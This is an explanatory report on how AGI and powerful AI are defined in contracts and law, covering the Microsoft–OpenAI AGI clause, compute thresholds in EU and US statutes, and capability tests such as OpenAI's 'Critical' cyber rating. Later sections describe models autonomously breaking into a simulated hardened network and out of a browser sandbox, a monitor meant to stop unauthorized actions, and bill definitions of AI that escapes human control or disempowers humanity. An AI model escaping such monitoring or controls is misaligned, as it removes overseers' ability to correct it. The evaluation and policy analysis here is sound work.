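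Press accounts differ on how the profit figure related to the older definition. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes it as an addition to a test based on outperforming humans. WIRED reported in June 2025 that the contract had two separate triggers: OpenAI's board could declare AGI under the Charter definition on its own, but Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had reached "sufficient AGI", the version based on profit. The Decoder also cites a source who said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration before 2030 than other reports suggested.

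The profit test measures commercial success, although it looks more precise than the Charter. A company could pass with an extremely popular product that is nowhere near human-level intelligence, or fail with a human-level system because competitors forced its prices down. The phrase "ability to generate" is also open to dispute because it requires a forecast of profits rather than a record of them. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the test would probably have protected Microsoft for years, however good the models became.

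The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a way of ending a deal than as a definition of AGI. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and $100 billion was the amount its systems had to be capable of earning for it to pay those returns in full. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in a 2019 email quoted by GeekWire that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". The companies could have agreed to the same terms without mentioning AGI.

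### An expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, and Microsoft had the power to block it. In June, The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. In October the two companies reached a compromise in which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

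The terms that OpenAI (2025) published also made less depend on whether AGI has been reached. The table shows when each of Microsoft's main rights would end under those terms.

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Licence for models and products, including any built after AGI | 2032, whatever happened |
| Exclusivity of its rights, and of Azure, its cloud service, as host for OpenAI's models when other companies' software calls on them | "Until" AGI |
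| Licence for confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |

The published terms also limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was "declared". So different provisions referred to AGI itself, to its declaration and to its verification. The summary doesn't make clear when exclusivity would have ended if OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had agreed in June, though the full contract may well settle this.

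The panel was a win for Microsoft, as Nolan says, because it protected the company against an early declaration of AGI. It did not protect against a late declaration, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. That mattered less to Microsoft, which would usually prefer to wait, although a declaration would have freed it from the limits on computing power.

The panel that decides whether a model is AGI needs a definition to apply. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI would not explain how it and Microsoft would choose the experts, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that the companies published no criteria. Aguilera Briones's comparison of definitions suggests that two honest panels could disagree about the same model because they used different definitions. Neither chief executive seemed to have much faith in the concept.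 Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella had dismissed companies' claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that the deal between them still stood. They wrote that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026), but they had not published the contractual definition, so outsiders did not know what it was. The 2019 contract became public in May, but the companies had amended their deal several times by then, so it doesn't prove which definition applied in February.

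### Payments without AGI

The definition remained in place for two more months. On 27 April OpenAI announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the share is 20% and the companies have not disclosed the cap. Microsoft kept its licence for models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity.

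Willison tentatively concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is clearly true for payments, but OpenAI's list of new terms leaves out Microsoft's licence for research methods, so that licence may still have a trigger based on AGI.

OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early by building AGI, and Microsoft gave up the chance to collect them indefinitely if AGI takes decades. In exchange, neither has to worry about when the other thinks AGI has arrived. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he thought AGI was here, the remark had no effect on the payments. Under the October terms, lawyers might have had to work out whether his remark counted as a declaration.

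Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called it "almost inevitable" that the debate about AGI would become a contractual dispute, but the companies avoided one by negotiating. Had they gone to court, the judge would probably have started with who had the right to decide whether AGI had been reached. When a contract leaves a decision to one party, American courts usually ask whether that party decided in good faith. When it leaves a technical question to a neutral expert, they usually accept the answer unless there was fraud or bias, or the expert answered a different question. The table applies these rules to each version, although the exact wording of the contracts could change the result.

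| Version | Who decides | What a court could examine | How the terms became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: Charter definition | OpenAI's board | Whether the board acted in good faith | OpenAI's website, then the trial exhibit |
| 2023: profits of about $100 billion | OpenAI, reportedly with Microsoft's approval | Financial forecasts, and Microsoft's reasons for any refusal | Press reports only |
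| October 2025: expert panel | OpenAI declares and the panel verifies | The panel's independence, and whether it applied the agreed definition | Published summary, without the definition or the panel's rules |
| April 2026: fixed dates and a cap | Nobody needs to decide whether AGI exists | Dates and payments | Published summary, without the amount of the cap |

Good-faith review would have been a weak check on the board in 2019, because the Charter defines AGI so loosely that directors could honestly have argued either that a strong model was AGI or that it wasn't. The definition would still have stopped the most brazen declarations, since a board that called a mediocre chatbot AGI would have had trouble showing that it believed this.

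### Musk asks a court to find AGI

Musk asked a judge to decide whether AGI had arrived, although he wasn't a party to Microsoft's licence with OpenAI. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars. On 29 February 2024 he sued in a California state court, saying OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for humanity. Among other things, he wanted a "judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a research project he knew about only from press reports.

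His complaint relied on GPT-4's exam results, including a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam and 77% on a sommelier exam. It also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

This was thin evidence that GPT-4 met the contract's definition of AGI. Passing a bar exam does not show that a system can do a lawyer's work, and the researchers had called GPT-4 incomplete. Musk claimed in the complaint that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the definition required it to outperform them at most such work. He made no real attempt to show that GPT-4 was highly autonomous. He also had to explain why a court should decide a question that the licence left to OpenAI's board, which made his claim that Microsoft had captured the board so important.

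No judge ruled on any of this. Musk dropped the case in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. By the trial in spring 2026, the new case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped with the breach. AGI came up often because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but according to The Information, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from detailing AGI's risks.

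On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge thought the jury's factual finding would be hard to overturn. Even a successful appeal might not produce a legal definition of AGI, since the charitable-trust claims don't require one.

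### Would a research definition have worked?

Researchers have proposed more structured definitions than the Charter's. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts AI systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. The table lists the paper's performance levels with examples from the time.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
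|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
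| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

A contract triggered by "Competent AGI", as Morris and colleagues define it, would have avoided several of the Charter's problems. Their definition compares a system with the median skilled adult, excludes physical work, and leaves autonomy to a separate scale. It is also based on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so neither company could have delayed the trigger by not deploying a model.

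A general system has to reach the stated percentile on most cognitive tasks, but the paper leaves the list of tasks to future work, so the parties would still have had to write the test. They would also have had to name a level, because the paper already classed ChatGPT as an "Emerging AGI". A clause that simply adopted the paper's meaning of "AGI" could have taken effect in 2023.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide much of what is missing, because they give specific tasks for each of their ten abilities. The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, but they are enough to show how the calculation would work in a contract.

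| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Equal weights are easy to understand, but nothing about intelligence requires them, and a company with money at stake would ask for different ones. The next table shows the totals under three other weightings.

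| Weighting | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% |
| Leave out storing long-term memories | 30% | 63% |
| Office work: the first four abilities count 20% each and the other six share 20% | 39% | 79% |
| Learning on the job: storing long-term memories counts 30% and the other nine share 70% | 21% | 44% |

Suppose a contractual right arises when OpenAI releases a model that scores 75%. Under the office weighting, it arises with GPT-5's release in August 2025. Under the other weightings, it has not yet arisen. At a pass mark of 60%, GPT-5 also qualifies when long-term storage is left out, and at 50% it also qualifies with equal weights. At 35%, which is too low to sensibly be called AGI, the right would arise under the office weighting with GPT-4's release in March 2023, more than two years earlier than under equal weights.

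Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark at 100%, so the weights don't affect whether a system passes. It needs full marks for every ability that has any weight. This is a demanding test, but there is a good argument for it. As they point out, a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

In a contract, however, the trigger date would depend entirely on whichever ability came last. A developer could delay the trigger by leaving long-term memory out of its models, or hasten it by training them on the test's tasks. Using the test would also have changed the bargain between Microsoft and OpenAI, because the test measures cognitive abilities and the Charter's definition is about work. A model might be very profitable with no long-term memory, or bad at running a business despite perfect recall of every conversation.

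## Compute thresholds as a substitute for capability words

Legislators who want to cover the most capable AI models avoid having to define "powerful" AI by setting thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York chose 10^26. Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar substitution when they largely replaced their AGI trigger with fixed dates and a cap on payments.

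### Why legislators count operations

Bigger training runs tend to produce better models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which those trained with more computing operations were clearly better at predicting the next piece of text. Training compute is less closely linked to useful skills. It gives some indication of average performance across many tasks but is a poor guide to performance on any single one. A regulator would therefore learn little from a model's training compute about a particular danger, such as help with designing a pathogen.

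The main advantage of a compute count is that it is available early. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, but a developer has to plan its use of chips before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know whether a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final large training run begins. In principle, outsiders can also check the count against a cloud provider's records. Because so much computation is expensive, students and most small companies fall below a high threshold.

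The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), listing all these tasks is not feasible, so the Commission uses a count of 10^23 operations as a guide instead.

### The thresholds in the EU, California and New York

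The table sets out two EU thresholds and the two American ones.

| Rule | Figure | What counts | Revenue test | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for general-purpose models | More than 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Operations that directly update the model's parameters | None | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content publicly |
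| EU presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training and private synthetic data | None | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original training and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, for the heavier duties | All frontier developers publish transparency reports; large ones also publish and follow a safety framework |
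| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Training operations, under a definition aligned with California's | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Much the same as California's |

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July, still has the 10^25 figure.

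Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill already had a numerical threshold, so a number evidently isn't enough to make a law specific. In March 2026 she signed amendments that gave New York its present test and brought the law close to California's law.

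All these laws also still use capability words, although the compute count decides most cases and people argue about generality only in unusual ones. Under the EU guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. California and New York limit their laws to "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data and designed for generality of output.

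### How to estimate the number

A language model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and its training tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards from the error. Passing the error to earlier parts of the model takes about two more operations per parameter, and calculating how to change the parameter itself takes another two. That makes six operations for each parameter and each token:

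operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission accepts this estimate for large dense language models. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, such as those that relate the tokens in a passage to one another.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Training it on half the tokens takes 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Both totals are far above the 10^23 guideline and well below the American thresholds.

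A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. A second developer whose model falls below that threshold has none of those duties unless the Commission intervenes. The second model is probably somewhat weaker, but nobody has shown that danger rises sharply at 10^25 operations. If its ten trillion training tokens contained much more virology than the first model's, it could be the more dangerous of the two.

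The threshold is also inexact, because the Commission asks developers for an estimate that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A model with an honest estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could therefore have a true count on the other side of the threshold.

Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's example uses NVIDIA's H100 chip, at 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, this would cost about $11 million, and 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both kinds of estimate, because a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false report.

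### What the count misses

Developers used to do nearly all of a model's training in one large initial run. They now do much more of it afterwards, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this later training took about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The EU and California both count later training by the same developer toward their compute thresholds, but in the EU it can matter who does the training.

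Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, then uses another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If an unrelated company instead downloads the original model and does the same extra training, the finished model could be identical, but the guidelines would not normally treat that company as the provider of a new model, because it has used less than a third of the original computation.

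Synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model, creates a similar oddity. The EU counts the operations used to generate it, including those used for samples the developer discards, but only if the data is not publicly accessible. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the parameters don't have to be adjusted. Suppose the model with ten trillion training tokens got five trillion of them from a 500-billion-parameter model. Generating them took about 5 × 10^24 operations, which raises the total from 6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. If those five trillion tokens were publicly accessible, the total would stay at 6 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because developers often can't tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. A developer could exploit the exception by publishing its own synthetic data, but its competitors could then use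 that data too.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is a more serious gap because the smaller model can acquire many of the larger one's abilities. The EU guidelines don't require the developer to count the operations that trained the larger model. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would count as 1.2 × 10^24 operations, plus any used to generate private data, even if training the larger model took 10^26. Counting the larger model's operations would also work badly, because every small model distilled from one above the threshold would then be above it too, however weak it was.

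Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version of New York's act signed in December 2025 covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, whereas California's law doesn't mention distillation. New York's final definition, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, dropped that provision and refers only to the 10^26 figure.

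Some models use only a few of their parameters for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting all the parameters into the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations. Using only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is much closer to the number of operations the chips performed and is only a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the later training brings the total to about 4 × 10^24. R1 rivalled OpenAI's leading reasoning model on several tests when it came out in January 2025, so a model could be close to the frontier without triggering the EU's presumption.

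R1 also benefits from extra computation during use. A reasoning model can write many intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can run it many times and keep the best result. A 100-billion-parameter model needs roughly 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens and 2 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer attempt might solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but neither changes the number of operations used in training. A customer can therefore get better results from a model than its developer did without changing its legal category.

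### Falling costs

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the cost fell to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

These figures measure the price of using a model, not the number of operations needed to train it. The price of an answer can fall because chips get cheaper, because companies accept lower profits or because a smaller model has become good enough. Only the last of these has much to do with training, and even then the smaller model may owe its ability to a larger one. The figures therefore don't show that developers need 13 times fewer training operations each year to match a given score.

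Compute thresholds become less informative as models get cheaper to use. If an answer costs almost nothing, people can afford to let a model below the threshold work on a problem for much longer, or to run thousands of copies of it.

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models while missing some dangerous ones. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can afford to use 10^25 operations to train a model, so the law covers more developers without anyone amending it. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so models that would once have been above the threshold fall below it.

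### A filter, not a measure of danger

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. They see a threshold as a way to choose which models to examine more closely, with capability tests as a second stage. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and say that it need not be perfect because the Commission can add models it misses. On this view, some paperwork for developers of harmless models above the threshold is acceptable if the threshold helps identify dangerous models early.

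A developer can evade a compute threshold by training less, but it will usually get a worse model. Companies at the frontier are competing too hard to accept that, and their largest runs are probably far above 10^25 FLOP anyway. Gaming is a bigger concern among companies just behind them, for which halving the tokens or relying on distillation might make business sense. Erben and colleagues warn that, in the long run, any definition of cumulative compute will encourage designs that comply with the rule while defeating its purpose.

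The case for using compute thresholds as a filter is strongest if crossing them leads only to scrutiny. In the EU, substantive duties begin when a model meets the threshold, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. How well the filter works therefore depends on how easily a developer can get a model above the threshold excluded and how readily the Commission designates models below it.

### Rebutting, designating and updating

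Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer and suggest evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. They rule out arguments based on safeguards, because the Commission considers that safeguards control the risks but don't remove them. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

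To rebut the presumption, a developer will usually have to argue about the capability words that the compute threshold was meant to replace. The Act reserves the systemic-risk category for models whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't treat that level as fixed. In 2024, the developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could have had trouble showing that the model was well behind the most advanced ones. The developer would probably find this much easier now.

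The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data and the amount of computation. The Act's preamble adds the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's guidance on AI agents says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model like R1 could therefore come under the systemic-risk rules because an official considered it autonomous, although the Act has no scale for measuring autonomy. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

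Designation could close many of the gaps, but only if the Commission uses it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes a note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the systemic-risk criteria among the deprioritised items.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new statute, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In the months before enforcement began, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

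Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. A threshold meant to select the few most advanced models for study has to rise as those models grow. Erben and colleagues favour selecting the most advanced models and recommend 10^26, partly because regulators can only evaluate so many. But they also report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would keep pace with the frontier for only about a year and a half.

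One proposal is to review the compute threshold twice a year, or to tie it to the largest known training run, perhaps at a tenth of that run's size. A moving threshold would stay relevant for longer, but a developer could no longer tell from its own plans whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on how much compute its competitors used.

The American laws are simpler and less flexible. SB 53 has no procedure for rebutting the classification or designating a model below 10^26. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. This gives developers more certainty but leaves a model like R1 outside the law, however capable it proves to be.

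### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should focus on the companies that develop the most advanced AI, not on individual models. The law could apply to a company once its spending on AI research and development passed a set amount. The company's duties would then extend to how it runs its research, protects its models and uses them internally.

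A threshold based on a developer's total spending on AI research would avoid many of the accounting problems with compute thresholds. A large developer could not get under it by splitting training between two models, distilling one model into another or moving computation from training to use, because its total spending would still be high. Regulators would also not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Accountants already measure company spending, although they would need rules about which projects count as AI research.

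A purely company-based rule would miss a small team that obtained a dangerous model cheaply, which distillation and better training methods make easier. It could also burden a large company whose AI projects are harmless. A company might try to stay below the limit by moving research into a subsidiary, so California counts affiliates' revenue.

California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. Their laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties depend on revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of a developer's capacity to cause harm. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and almost no customers could train a model with 10^27 operations. It would have to publish a transparency report, but not the safety framework required of a rival that used less compute, still above the threshold, and had $600 million in sales.

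New York's original test would have covered that start-up. The December 2025 version defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the March amendments replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. The change gave companies a single standard in both states, but the spending test was a better guide to which companies were building the largest models. The spending test would have needed updating too, since $100 million buys more operations whenever chips get cheaper.

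## Capability tests and definitions of superintelligence in legislation

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold depends on what tests or expert judgment show a model can do, so it could cover a cheaply trained model like DeepSeek's R1 if that model turned out to be dangerous. The drawback is that someone has to assess the model's capabilities, usually after the developer has spent most of the training budget.

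Setting a capability threshold takes four steps: naming a harmful ability, choosing a test for it, setting a pass mark and attaching a duty. AI companies already do this for their own models. The American bills that define "superintelligence" are much more specific about the ability and the duty than about the test and the pass mark.

### How OpenAI rates a model "Critical"

OpenAI has a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the level above "High". A model reaches it by being able to do either of two things:

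- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened" (well-protected) targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra with benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on that version. During the new test, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

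OpenAI did not give a pass mark. The 100% score could have overstated Astra's ability and the 39% score was far from perfect, but neither was decisive. The company concluded from all the evidence together that Astra was Critical. That is a reasonable way for a company to decide on its own precautions, but a statute that punishes people would need more precise terms than "many" systems and "hardened" targets.

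The resulting duty is to have stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, initially limited its advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorized.

No American statute uses OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but it can still have legal force. California requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so OpenAI could violate state law by ignoring its own threshold. OpenAI still has a good deal of control over this rule, because it can change the threshold if it publishes and explains the change.

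### What the Zero Energy test showed

OpenAI's rating later received some outside support. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help. The institute's earlier test networks contained a weakness for the models to find, but Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

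Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it. The table gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
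| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. However, all the runs used the same network, so they don't measure how often the model would succeed on a different one.

The result fits the second half of OpenAI's definition quite well, because the models attacked a hardened target from start to finish. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not previously seen in its test networks. One simulated network can't show that a model could break into "many" real critical systems, but OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two halves. The institute said its results supported the Critical rating for both models.

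The test conditions limit what the result shows. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the result then reveals little about what the public can do with it. The lack of defenders matters more, since a security team would have had several hours to notice even the fastest attack.

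The setup error casts the most doubt on the rating. If the extra access let the models skip a difficult step, they did not quite complete the attack from start to finish. The institute would have to repeat the test without the error to find out how much the extra access helped.

Another outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may agree about the model but define "hardened" differently. If "Critical" were a statutory term, a developer's lawyer would probably stress that difference.

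### Superintelligence and AGI in American bills

None of the American bills that define superintelligence is law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an early definition in September 2025 in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the bill, a system is an artificial superintelligence only if it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

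Very little in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill depends on that definition, though. The bill's main duties apply to developers of "advanced" systems, which it identifies by compute, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California. These developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. According to Congress Docket, violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and the programme's tasks would include helping Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence.

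A defence bill from U.S. Senator Mike Rounds, *S. 2604* (2025), also gives "AGI" a modest role. It would have the Defense Department set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The bill defines AGI, in BillTrack50's paraphrase, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The word "potential" makes this definition very loose, but a committee can study AGI without an exact threshold. Congress included a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in its defence act for fiscal year 2026.

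The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would attach a prohibition to the word. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, define superintelligence in two alternative ways:

- AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or better cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks;
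- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first alternative is much easier to satisfy than the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. It requires "a broad range" of domains instead of most domains, and doesn't require autonomy or self-modification. It also sounds more like a definition of AGI than of superintelligence, since a system that only matched people would qualify.

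Current models may already meet the bill's definition. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A prosecutor could add programming, cybersecurity and scientific work and argue that these make up a broad range. A defence lawyer would ask which humans the bill means and how many domains make a range broad, neither of which the definition specifies.

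Three other proposals, none of which is law, depend on capability in different ways. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would have to know beforehand whether a model counted as advanced. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer's main risk would be that the regulator judges its model dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The regulator would then have to compare models over time, which requires a scale that stays meaningful as they improve rather than a single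 pass mark.

### Would the "precursor" traits ban today's AI?

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban much more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including a system that a company keeps for internal use.

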